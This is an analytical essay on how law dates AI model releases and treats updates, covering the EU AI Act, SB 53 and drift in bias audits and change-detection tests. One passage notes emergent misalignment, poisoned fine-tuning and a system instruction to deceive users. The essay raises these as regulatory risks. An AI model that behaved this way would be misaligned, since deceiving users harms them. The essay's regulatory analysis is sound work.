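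Outsiders can sometimes date a withdrawal more precisely than a release. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute on 12 June. A request at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time succeeded, and the next, at 6:59, returned an error. It was already 13 June in Brussels, so the date of the withdrawal still depends on the time zone.

Mythos 5 shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it on 9 June only to a small group of vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity. This still counts as deployment under the state definition, because the partners are third parties and received the model to protect software, not to evaluate it. In the EU, a vetted release would count if at least one customer there received the model commercially. If all the partners were American, Mythos 5 alone would not have reached the EU market. The underlying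 model may still have reached it through Fable 5, which raises the question of whether two products with the same weights and different safeguards need separate release dates.

### Should the date be early or late?

The case for an early date is that the risk to outsiders begins with the first outside user. Bad medical advice from a preview can injure someone as seriously as the same advice given after the official launch. Early users may also need the safety documents most, since the provider knows least about the model's faults at that point. And if providers can postpone their duties by labeling a model a "preview", they have a reason to keep the label on longer.

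Supporters of a later date can reply that providers find many of those faults by testing with users. Schnurr notes that previews with specialised customers reveal problems that standard benchmarks miss. A company may try several candidate versions and release only one. If each candidate triggered the full set of duties, the company might test fewer of them externally, and the version it released could be less safe. Schnurr also warns against an exemption so generous that it undermines the Act.

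OpenAI's withdrawal of an o4-mini snapshot in June 2025 supports both sides. Live use revealed a problem that earlier tests had evidently missed, but by then customers had already been exposed to it.

The argument for waiting is strongest for a leaderboard or a brief, opt-in trial, where people know they are testing something. It is much weaker once people rely on the model for ordinary work, as they did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Legal duties can also begin at different times, and some do not depend on when a preview became a release. For example, EU providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen during training. Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

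### The release date of M

M's closed preview began on 5 October 2026, and its general release followed 42 days later, on 16 November. Under the AI Act, 5 October is the better date if any of the invited users were in the Union, because M's provider was already supplying the model to another company, which had built it into a commercial app. If all the invited users were outside the Union, the date would be 16 November. Even with users in the Union, the provider could argue for 16 November if the preview was a genuine test and nobody relied on the app for medical advice. The Act's duties for general-purpose models already applied on both days, so the choice affects only whether M's documents were on time.

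In California, the date depends on the main purpose of the preview, assuming M is large enough to be a frontier model. The app maker was combining M with other software, which is one of the uses listed in the definition. This again favours 5 October, unless the provider can show that it gave access mainly to evaluate M. A transparency report published on 16 November would be 42 days late if the preview counts as the release, and on time if it doesn't.

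New York and Illinois would date the deployment the same way, but their laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027. M will already be in use by then, so the duty to report on a new model at deployment will not have applied to its launch. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois disclosure requirement takes effect the same day, while the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later. If M's provider is a large developer operating the model in Illinois, it will have to file the disclosure statement in January 2027, whichever day in 2026 counts as M's release.

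## When an update makes a new model or a new product

M's first release falls on one of two days in autumn 2026. By the following summer, people who use the symptom app are getting answers from a model with new weights, a new filter and the app maker's own fine-tuning. If the law treats any of these changes as creating a new model or product, there is a second release date, and the release duties apply again. EU law has two tests for whether a change does this. For high-risk AI systems, the test compares the change with what the provider planned and assessed at the start. For general-purpose models, the European Commission considers who did the training and how much computing power it took. The same update can count as creating something new under one test but not the other.

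### The test for high-risk systems

An AI system is high-risk under the AI Act if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body, as many medical devices do. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and demonstrate that they have done so through a conformity assessment.

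Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, left the definition alone, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It comes down to three questions:

1. Did the change happen after the system went on the market or into service?
2. Was it absent from the plans and expectations in the initial conformity assessment?
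3. Did it affect the system's compliance with the requirements, or alter the purpose for which the provider had assessed it?

If all three answers are yes, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment. The Act's *Recital 128* goes further and treats the result as a new AI system. Schnurr notes that if another company made the change, that company becomes the provider of the modified system.

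The size of a change alone doesn't determine whether a provider needs a new assessment. A provider can replace half the system without one if the first assessment covered the replacement, while a small unplanned change can require one.

The third question is hard because the article and the recital set different tests. The article covers only changes that actually affect compliance, while the recital covers any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override it. The difference matters for language models because nobody can tell from a list of changed weights whether the new version is less accurate for older job applicants. Under the recital's wording, the provider would need a new assessment because of that uncertainty, but under the article's wording it could test the new version first and might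 find that it needed no new assessment.

As an exception, changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. Suppose a hiring tool adjusts itself to recruiters' choices, and its provider has shown in the assessment that accuracy will stay above 90% and that the gap between the selection rates for men and women will stay below five percentage points. If the gap drifts from two points to four, the tool is still the same system. If it reaches seven, it is outside the range the provider assessed, and the exception no longer applies.

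The recital describes this kind of learning as automatic, so it may not cover a company like Cursor, which trains and releases each checkpoint itself. Such a company could still describe its retraining plans in the initial assessment and rely on the second question. Medical device regulators already approve plans of this kind.

### Five changes to a hiring tool

In a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using the tool to assess existing employees for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate the model, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably be a substantial modification unless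 they were all anticipated in the first assessment. The retailer would then have to act as the provider of a high-risk system.

Four milder versions of the case are much less clear:

| Change | Why it is hard to classify |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises | The data and functions stay the same, but the tool affects more people |
| The HR department retrains it on the last twelve months of applications | The data are of the same kind, but results may shift between demographic groups |
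| The HR department changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | It uses the vendor's own settings page and changes no code |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one | Accuracy changes significantly, perhaps for the better |

Schnurr leaves all four cases open. The first seems the easiest to me, because the vendor had the tool assessed for entry-level retail jobs and choosing a finance director is a different purpose. But both uses are recruitment, and Schnurr considers it unclear how far a purpose can expand within one Annex III category. In the third case, a vendor that supplies a settings page can hardly claim it didn't foresee the page being used, though it may not have assessed every combination of settings.

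The fourth case is the usual situation for an app that runs on a hosted model. The answer depends on what the vendor wrote at the beginning. A broad initial assessment costs more than a narrow one, but fewer later updates will fall outside it. Schnurr calls the choice of scope strategic, and it is one reason two vendors could make the same update and have different obligations.

A system can also become high-risk without an update. If a company builds a CV-ranking tool on a general chatbot, it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Experts disagree about more casual use. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that an HR department that runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening becomes a provider immediately, even if staff check the results by hand. Schnurr is less sure about staff who use an assistant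 to summarise CVs or compare candidates, and warns that a low threshold would turn a great many ordinary users into providers.

The chatbot's own provider may also be responsible. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that under the Commission's draft classification guidelines of May 2026, a system marketed as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

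The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification itself, which are listed as planned in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Schnurr described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Schnurr suggests that they should list changes that do and don't qualify, and cover filters, system instructions and human oversight as well as the model.

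### When one system's update degrades another

Schnurr's second case is a hospital with four AI systems from four vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward. It also uses A's estimate, giving high-risk patients a sensitive alarm and low-risk patients a less sensitive one so that nurses don't get constant false alerts. System D helps to allocate beds, partly from C's output.

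The vendor of A retrains it on more, and more recent, patient data, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The vendor declared the update in advance, so A is probably not a new system. But A's scores now mean something different. Suppose a typical 80-year-old used to score 9% and now scores 6%, and C's alarm becomes more sensitive at 8%. The new score may be more accurate, but C's vendor tested the alarm with the old scores, and this patient now gets the less sensitive setting. C itself has not changed, but it could miss a deterioration that it would have caught the week before.

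The risk to the hospital's patients has changed, even though none of the four systems has undergone a substantial modification. The definition compares each system only with its own assessment. Schnurr finds it unclear who should be responsible. A's vendor may not know that C exists, and C's vendor may not know that A has changed. The hospital knows about both systems but may lack the means to test them together.

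Small updates to a single system can also add up. If a provider treats any loss of accuracy below one percentage point as routine and each update lowers accuracy by half a point, ten updates lower it by five points. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, while acknowledging the extra work. Schnurr otherwise favours leaving routine changes outside the rules. CERRE's series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that position. The worry about discouraging improvements is still fair, because a hospital that has to pay for a new assessment every time it fixes a model may put off fixing it.

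### One third of the original computing power

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a model's lifecycle starts at its large pre-training run, the first long stage of training, in which the model learns from an enormous collection of text. Any further training by the same provider, before or after release, is part of that lifecycle. It doesn't create a new model or change the date of first supply. The Commission expects the provider to keep its documentation up to date throughout.

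The guidelines have a separate rule for downstream modifiers, meaning other companies that retrain the model. Such a company becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is retraining that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company above that threshold has a provider's duties only for its modification, so it must document what it changed and which new training data it used.

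The line is very high. Suppose M took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, which puts the line at 4 × 10^25. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for every parameter (roughly, every weight) and every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Say M has 200 billion parameters, and the app maker fine-tunes it on 20,000 sample conversations of 1,000 tokens each, going through the set three times. That makes 60 million tokens, and the calculation is:

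6 × (2 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^7) = 7.2 × 10^19 operations

The line is more than 550,000 times higher. To reach it, the app maker would have to train on about 33 trillion tokens.

Providers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot know or estimate the figure, the guidelines replace it with the Act's threshold, which is 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and 10^23 for other general-purpose models, and the modifier again takes one third. M counts as a model with systemic risk, so its fallback line is about 3.3 × 10^24, twelve times lower than the true one. For a smaller model the fallback would be about 3.3 × 10^22. The app maker's fine-tune would still be about 460 times too small. The fallback is usually stricter than the real figure because most models fall into these categories by exceeding the thresholds.

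M's provider, by contrast, could use 6 × 10^25 operations to retrain M, half the original amount, and M would remain the same model. Another company that used 4.1 × 10^25 would become a provider. This difference makes sense for assigning responsibility, since M's provider already has duties for M and the other company would otherwise have none, but it is a poor test of whether users are getting a different model.

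The compute rule also misses small changes with large effects. Hacker and Holweg point to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task unexpectedly makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. They add that an attacker can do a lot of damage with a few poisoned examples, and that someone could fine-tune a powerful model on posts from a hate forum. Each of these changes could take a tiny fraction of the original compute. A new filter or a rewritten system instruction takes no training at all, so it does not count under the rule, however much it changes the model's answers.

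The guidelines leave some room for such cases, because the one-third figure is only an indicator and the Commission accepts that each case needs its own assessment. The guidelines also don't bind the Court of Justice. But a company 550,000 times below that threshold is unlikely to ask whether it has become a provider.

### Extra time for older models and systems

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved several of the AI Act's dates. It did not change the deadline for older general-purpose models, which appears in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The dates are now:

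| Already on the market before | What it covers | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Must mark their output as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems on the Annex III list | Exempt until their design changes significantly |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems that are regulated products or their safety components | Exempt until their design changes significantly |

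High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. The Act's prohibitions also apply to old systems.

The cut-off for high-risk systems was uncertain until the summer. Slaughter and May warned in June that the exemption would still protect only systems on the market before 2 August 2026, although the rules would start much later. A system launched between those dates would have got the delay but not the exemption. The adopted text closed this gap by linking the exemption to the date the rules begin to apply. Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), takes this to mean the corresponding date for each type of system.

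The new law also explains that a provider that lawfully supplied one unit of a given type and model before the cut-off can go on supplying others afterwards, as long as the design stays the same. This is easy to apply to a lift, but a hosted system has no separate units, since every customer uses the same copy or an interchangeable one. The sensible equivalent is that a system that first went on sale in 2027 stays exempt, even for customers who subscribe in 2029, until the provider changes its design significantly.

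For these older systems, the trigger is a significant change in design, which Recital 177 of the AI Act treats as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But a substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't foresee in the initial conformity assessment, and a system that predates the rules may never have had an assessment under the Act. Its provider would have to compare the change with some other record of the original design. Without one, a regulator would have trouble showing that the design had changed.

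The exemption also gives providers an incentive to launch early and avoid major changes. A company can launch a basic version of its hiring tool in November 2027, keep the design stable and avoid the high-risk rules indefinitely. It would lose the exemption if it made a major improvement, even one that made the tool fairer.

The rule for general-purpose models differs because it has a final deadline, so a provider that leaves a model unchanged must still meet the duties unless it retires the model first. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI plans to remove it from the API on 14 January 2027, 200 days before its documents would be due.

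The lifecycle rule complicates the cut-off of 2 August 2025. The first GPT-5 snapshot is dated 7 August 2025, five days too late for the extra time. That is right if GPT-5 began with its own pre-training run. If OpenAI instead built it by further training a model that was already on sale, the guidelines would treat the two as one model, and the deadline would be August 2027. Customers cannot tell from the name which of these happened, though a regulator could ask OpenAI.

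### The Blue Guide and the Cyber Resilience Act

The AI Act took the idea of substantial modification from older EU product law. Schnurr sets out three criteria from the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on that law, for when a modified product counts as new. The modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the nature of the hazard or increase the level of risk, and someone must supply the modified product or put it into service. The Blue Guide has a parallel test for software and treats updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

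Under the Blue Guide's second criterion, a filter that only makes a system safer would not make the product new, because it neither creates a hazard nor increases a risk. The AI Act's definition, by contrast, includes changes that affect compliance and doesn't specify that the effect must be harmful. A regulator could reasonably interpret the Act in line with the Blue Guide, since Recital 128 refers to the established notion of substantial modification in product law.

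The Blue Guide also limits what a new assessment involves. The provider needn't repeat tests on aspects the modification doesn't affect, and has to update the documentation only where the modification has an impact. If the same approach applies under the AI Act, it would make reassessing a simple physical product much less burdensome. It may help less with a language model, because retraining can change behaviour with no obvious connection to the new data. A provider would need evidence that an aspect had stayed the same before it could skip the test.

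The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected hardware and software, has a definition of "substantial modification" structured like the AI Act's. Its recitals give software examples. A security update that lowers risk without changing the product's purpose is not a substantial modification, and neither, as a rule, is a new language or icon in the user interface. A new input field in an application can be one, because attackers may be able to send harmful data through it.

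On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published non-binding guidance on this law that explains what a substantial modification is and gives 67 practical examples on this and other subjects (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). Under the draft, as Schnurr describes it, the main question was whether an update introduced risks that the original assessment had not anticipated. The factors included new ways for an attack to enter, new attack scenarios, and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) welcomed the final text because its revisions made routine security fixes less likely to create disproportionate work. The coalition is not neutral, since it had asked for changes during the consultation.

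Schnurr thinks the AI Act guidelines could borrow this method but not its thresholds, because the AI Act protects more than cybersecurity. The method would suit a new tool or data connection fairly well. Someone can look at a plan to give a chatbot access to email and list the new ways it could go wrong. The method would be less useful for new weights, because the possible changes in behaviour are hard to list in full. A new bias in a hiring model, for example, usually shows up only in tests.

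### "Substantially modified" in California

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one, but does not define the quoted phrase. Large developers set their own methods for deciding what counts, so two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it. The advantage is that each company must publicly commit to a method before a particular update gives it a reason to avoid reporting.

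SB 53 is more exact about computing power, because it counts the developer's later training, including reinforcement learning, towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then does two rounds of reinforcement learning at 6 × 10^24 each. The first round brings the total to 9.6 × 10^25, which is still below the threshold. The second, though no bigger, brings it to 1.02 × 10^26. The model is then a frontier model, and the developer must publish a report when it deploys the result.

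The EU also adds up compute over time to decide whether a model has systemic risk, so in both the EU and California an update can bring an existing model under stricter rules for the first time. Neither system makes the app maker a frontier developer for fine-tuning M, even though M is above California's threshold. SB 53 applies to developers that have used, or intend to use, that much computing power themselves.

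### Combining compute with a scan for new risks

Hacker and Holweg accept the one-third threshold but think it needs a second criterion. Their paper discusses the Commission's draft, which already contained the one-third figure. They first consider two simpler approaches. Regulators could treat every fine-tune as potentially substantial until thorough tests show that the risks are unchanged. This fits the purpose of the Act, but many small companies couldn't afford the tests. Regulators could instead rely on compute alone, which is cheap and predictable but misses small changes that are dangerous.

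Their own proposal keeps the compute line and adds what they call consequence scanning. The company thinks through how the modified model could fail, using a method that engineers have long applied to machines and industrial processes. The method ranks possible failures by severity, expected frequency and ease of detection. The company becomes a provider if its fine-tune exceeds the one-third compute line or if the scan reveals major new risks, unless it has extensive evidence that the risk has not changed.

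Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass the scan, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. The scan also covers changes that involve no training. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally be harmless, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might not be. A system instruction to deceive users could also make the company a provider.

The compute half of the test has the weaknesses already described, and Hacker and Holweg admit that a threshold of one third may seem too high. They think it is acceptable only because the scan supplements it. They also expect compute to become less informative, since developers can now transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one with relatively little compute.

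The company that runs the scan wants to avoid a provider's duties, so it has a strong incentive to find nothing. The scan also works best for dangers that people can predict from the training data, whereas emergent misalignment is worrying because it is hard to predict from the training data. To catch it, a company would have to test the model's behaviour broadly, which would bring back much of the cost that the scan was supposed to avoid.

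Hacker and Holweg's description of a major risk is not entirely consistent either. They call a modification substantial if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk, but insubstantial if it improves several kinds of behaviour and worsens only one, provided the improvements are in the areas most relevant to the model's purpose. An update that makes a medical chatbot more accurate and less biased, but also more willing to describe lethal doses, could meet both descriptions.

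The legal basis is uncertain too. The AI Act's article on companies that modify someone else's product covers high-risk systems, not models. Hacker and Holweg extend it to models by analogy, citing a recital that limits a modifier's duties to its modification. They acknowledge that only the Court of Justice can settle the point. Still, I find their criticism of a rule based only on compute convincing, and even an imperfect scan would make a company write down what it expected to go wrong.

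### The three updates to M

The tests give different results for the three changes in the running example. The first column of results assumes that the app is a high-risk medical device already subject to the high-risk rules.

| Update | The app, as a high-risk system | M, under the Commission's guidelines | M, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New filter, 18 January 2027 | New system if the filter was unplanned and affects compliance | Same model | Depends on the provider's published method |
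| New weights, 1 March 2027 | Same test, and harder to pass without fresh evidence | Same model, unless the weights come from a new pre-training run | Report due if the model is new or substantially modified |
| App maker's fine-tune, 10 June 2027 | New system if unplanned and it affects compliance | App maker does not become a model provider | No duty for the app maker |

The fine-tune might get a different result under Hacker and Holweg's test. A scan of a model that gives medical advice could easily find serious risks. But Hacker and Holweg would leave many of those risks to the high-risk rules and ordinary liability law, because the danger comes from the app and not from M itself.

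The high-risk rules will not apply to a medical device until 2 August 2028. The app first went on sale in autumn 2026, so it is exempt. The three updates do not change that because they all happen before the cut-off. Under the old cut-off of 2 August 2026, the app would have missed the exemption by about two months. The app also does not get the extra time for marking AI-generated output, which was only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026.

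To keep the exemption after 2 August 2028, the app maker must avoid significant changes to the app's design, but it doesn't control the model, which is the most important part of that design. If M's provider replaces the weights in September 2028 and keeps the name M, a regulator could decide that the app has changed significantly, as in Schnurr's case of the vendor that replaces the underlying model. The app would then need a full conformity assessment because of another company's update, possibly one the app maker wasn't told about.

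## How long a test result describes the model being served

A fairness or safety test records how a model answered on a particular date. Suppose the app maker tests M in December 2026, finds that it gives women and men equally good advice, and still quotes the result the following summer. Facchini uses the term "temporal validity" for the period in which a result still accurately describes what a model name returns. Nobody can know in advance how long this period will last, because it depends on what the provider does.

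A test result can stop describing the model being served in two ways. Version drift means the name still refers to the same model, but the provider serves it differently, for example with new filters, default settings or hardware. Product drift means the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. M's new filter of 18 January 2027 is version drift, and its new weights of 1 March are product drift. These categories don't match the legal ones. Under the Commission's guidelines, M remains the same model after 1 March, but the December test describes weights that the provider no longer serves.

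### The venture-screening audit

Facchini ran the same bias test three times over 13 months to see how long a result lasts. Facchini gave each model the role of an investor, a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of the founder, then asked whether it would invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. The names suggested a gender and one of six origins. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology).

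Two genders, six origins, three names for each combination, two levels of prestige and three countries make 216 different founders. To even out random variation, each model judged every founder 25 times, which took 5,400 calls per pitch.

| Date | Models | Pitches | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |
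| Total | | | 248,400 |

The main result was the premium for founders from elite universities, measured as Cohen's d:

d = (average amount for elite founders − average amount for the others) / standard deviation of the amounts

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. Facchini doesn't claim that the premium is unfair, since there may be economic reasons to favour an elite degree. The premium suited the study because it was large and every model showed it.

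### One identifier, a year apart

Of the four models from 2025, only OpenAI's dated snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under its old name in September 2026. Its elite premium had fallen from d = 0.47 to d = 0.37, or from about €17,000 to €13,000. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, so changes to them cannot explain the difference.

Taken alone, the fall is weak evidence of a change. If each call counts as separate evidence, the fall is statistically significant, with p = 0.029 after correcting for testing nine effects. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. But the 5,400 calls used only 36 names, and 150 answers about one name provide little evidence of how the model treats other names. If each name counts as one piece of evidence instead, the corrected p-value is 0.585, far from significant.

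The better evidence is a joint test of all nine effects: the elite premium, the gender gap, five comparisons between origins and two between university countries. It gives p = 0.005 even with the name as the unit, so the overall pattern of bias probably changed, but the data can't show which effect was responsible. One candidate is the premium for French names over White American ones, which fell from 0.30 to zero, though that change also fails the stricter test on its own.

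When Facchini repeated the test in October 2026, the elite premium was 0.38, almost the same as five weeks earlier. This makes random variation between runs less likely to explain the change over the year, though a single repeat can't show how much runs normally vary. The 2025 data also don't record which model the API reported. OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the only evidence that this snapshot gave the 2025 answers is the saved program that requested it.

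### The models that replaced the others

By September 2026 the other three models were no longer available, at least on the service the study had used. The next table compares each original with the successor its provider offered. The gap is the average investment in elite founders minus the average investment in other founders, counting a refusal to invest as zero.

| Original model | What happened to it | Gap, original | Gap, successor |
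|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-4.1 | Shutdown due 14 January 2027 | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Google gemini-2.0-flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Together AI withdrew it from its pay-per-use service on 14 May 2026 | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral mistral-large-2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

In all four pairs, the overall pattern of bias differed between the original and the successor. Only DeepSeek's change in the elite gap remained statistically significant after correction for all 36 comparisons across the pairs. The original DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, however, the gap shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at the amounts paid to funded founders would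 report that the bias had fallen by more than two thirds, although the average gap across all founders had more than doubled.

A larger d does not always mean a larger gap in euros. Mistral's elite premium rose from d = 0.23 to d = 0.51 while the gap in euros fell slightly. This happened because d is the gap divided by the standard deviation, which was €106,000 for the old model's amounts and €39,000 for the new model's.

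Only the OpenAI pair was tested on the same day. In the other three pairs, the successor was tested a year after the original, so the study can't separate the effect of the new model from anything else that changed in that year. This matters for explaining why bias changes, but it matters less to a company still relying on a 2025 audit, because both the new model and any other changes since then affect that company.

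Some results changed within five weeks. The elite premium of Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the increase held after correction. But the October run went much faster after its first fifth, which suggests that Anthropic's servers were handling the requests differently. The premium of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of the September run. A single run gives only a rough figure for a model this unstable.

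The October round used six pitches, from logistics software to health technology. The elite premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from gpt-5.6-sol. But the size of the premium varied with the pitch, and for each of the other five models, the largest premium was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest.

Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares the bias, but that an audit result describes a model only at the date of the audit. The evidence for a shared bias is strong within this task, since the elite premium was positive in all sixteen runs on the original pitch. The evidence that a fixed snapshot drifts is weaker, because the study covers one task and most models had only one repeat. Facchini also wrote the theory, including its predictions about drift, after collecting the data from both Septembers,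 so those data can illustrate the theory but can't independently confirm it.

Research on open models also suggests that test results can become outdated as a product changes. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared three generations in each of four lines of open-source chat models and found that trustworthiness test scores did not transfer from one generation to the next. The generations also differed in size (Google's Gemma grew from 7 to 9 to 12 billion parameters), so the comparison can't isolate the cause of the score changes.

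### Telling a change from chance

Concern about drift goes back at least to 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared GPT-4's answers from March and June of that year. The share of its computer code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. As *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out, the study explicitly compared different versions, so it is an early example of how much a new version can change and doesn't show that a fixed snapshot drifted. Chishti and colleagues nonetheless cite the result as a fall without any change of version.

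An unchanged model can give two different answers to the same question, so asking twice isn't enough to detect a silent update. An outsider has to run a two-sample test, which means collecting many answers before and after the suspected change, then working out how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test for whether a language model being served has been altered. They sent 25 prompts about ten times each and compared the answers position by position. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test typically caught 77.4% of alterations such as rounding the weights or adding a hidden watermark. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's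 published weights.

Test prompts can reveal an update even if they don't resemble the data used for it. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and could detect the change from how it continued Wikipedia articles.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is tolerable for a single audit, but not for continuous monitoring. Someone who ran the test every hour would run it 8,760 times a year and get about 438 false alarms from a model that never changed. If the test required stronger evidence before raising an alarm, it would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real changes.

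### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. The probabilities come as natural logarithms, so 50% becomes −0.69. These log-probabilities contain much more information than the one token the model picks, just as the exact weighting of a die is more informative than one throw.

Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log-probabilities. The numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because the servers process each request together with other customers' requests. The method therefore averages several replies from each period. If a₁ to aₙ are the average log-probabilities of n tokens before the suspected change, and b₁ to bₙ are the averages afterwards, the test calculates:

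S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Suppose the outsider collects ten replies in each period, and three tokens appear in them:

| Possible first token | Average before | Average after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.12 |
| I | −1.20 | −1.05 | 0.15 |
| It | −2.60 | −2.63 | 0.03 |

The differences add up to 0.30, so S is 0.10. To find out whether chance could explain this, the outsider pools all twenty replies, splits them at random into two groups of ten and calculates S again, repeating this 1,000 times. If 4 of the 1,000 splits give an S of 0.10 or more, the p-value is 0.004. An outsider who accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm would conclude that something had changed.

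Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 290 altered versions of five open models. They measured accuracy as the probability that the test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing would have an accuracy of 0.5 and a perfect test 1. Their method had an accuracy of 0.915, and one request an hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The test from 2024 had an accuracy of 0.67 and would cost $146. Repeating a set of algebra questions had an accuracy of 0.878 and would cost $332.

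They then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is one model as offered by one company. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. Two companies they asked about earlier suspected changes declined to give details, and two others didn't reply.

None of the 37 was at OpenAI, although the researchers tracked 19 of its endpoints. This is only mildly reassuring, because they set a very high threshold to avoid false alarms. A change counted only if S was at least 1.0 and also 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. The shift in the example above, with S at 0.10, would not have counted. The monitoring also covered only the first months of the year in which gpt-4.1's pattern of bias changed, so the two findings don't conflict.

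The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them.

### Detecting changes from the words alone

The remaining endpoints give an outsider only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts that make two first tokens almost equally likely. It sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, to zero. The model should then always choose the most likely token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny numerical differences on the server can change which one it chooses. A very small change to the weights is often enough to break the tie, after which the model gives the same token every time.

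Suppose M begins its answer to one such prompt with "Yes" half the time and "No" the other half, and the outsider has recorded both in 50 earlier requests. The outsider now sends three more. If all three answers begin with the same word, the tie may have disappeared, but an unchanged model would also do this 25% of the time, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way. Sending ten requests instead would cut the false alarm rate to 0.2% but cost more than three times as much.

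The alternative is to use several prompts and decide how many must agree. The figures below assume five prompts with three requests each, and an 80% chance that a real change breaks each tie, independently of the others.

| Raise the alarm if the answers are uniform for | False alarms | Real changes caught |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of the 5 prompts | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| At least 3 | 10% | 97% |
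| At least 4 | 1.6% | 84% |
| All 5 | 0.1% | 44% |

No row is best for everyone. A hospital might accept extra false alarms if each one only triggers a cheap second check, while a regulator accusing a provider of hiding an update would need a much stricter rule.

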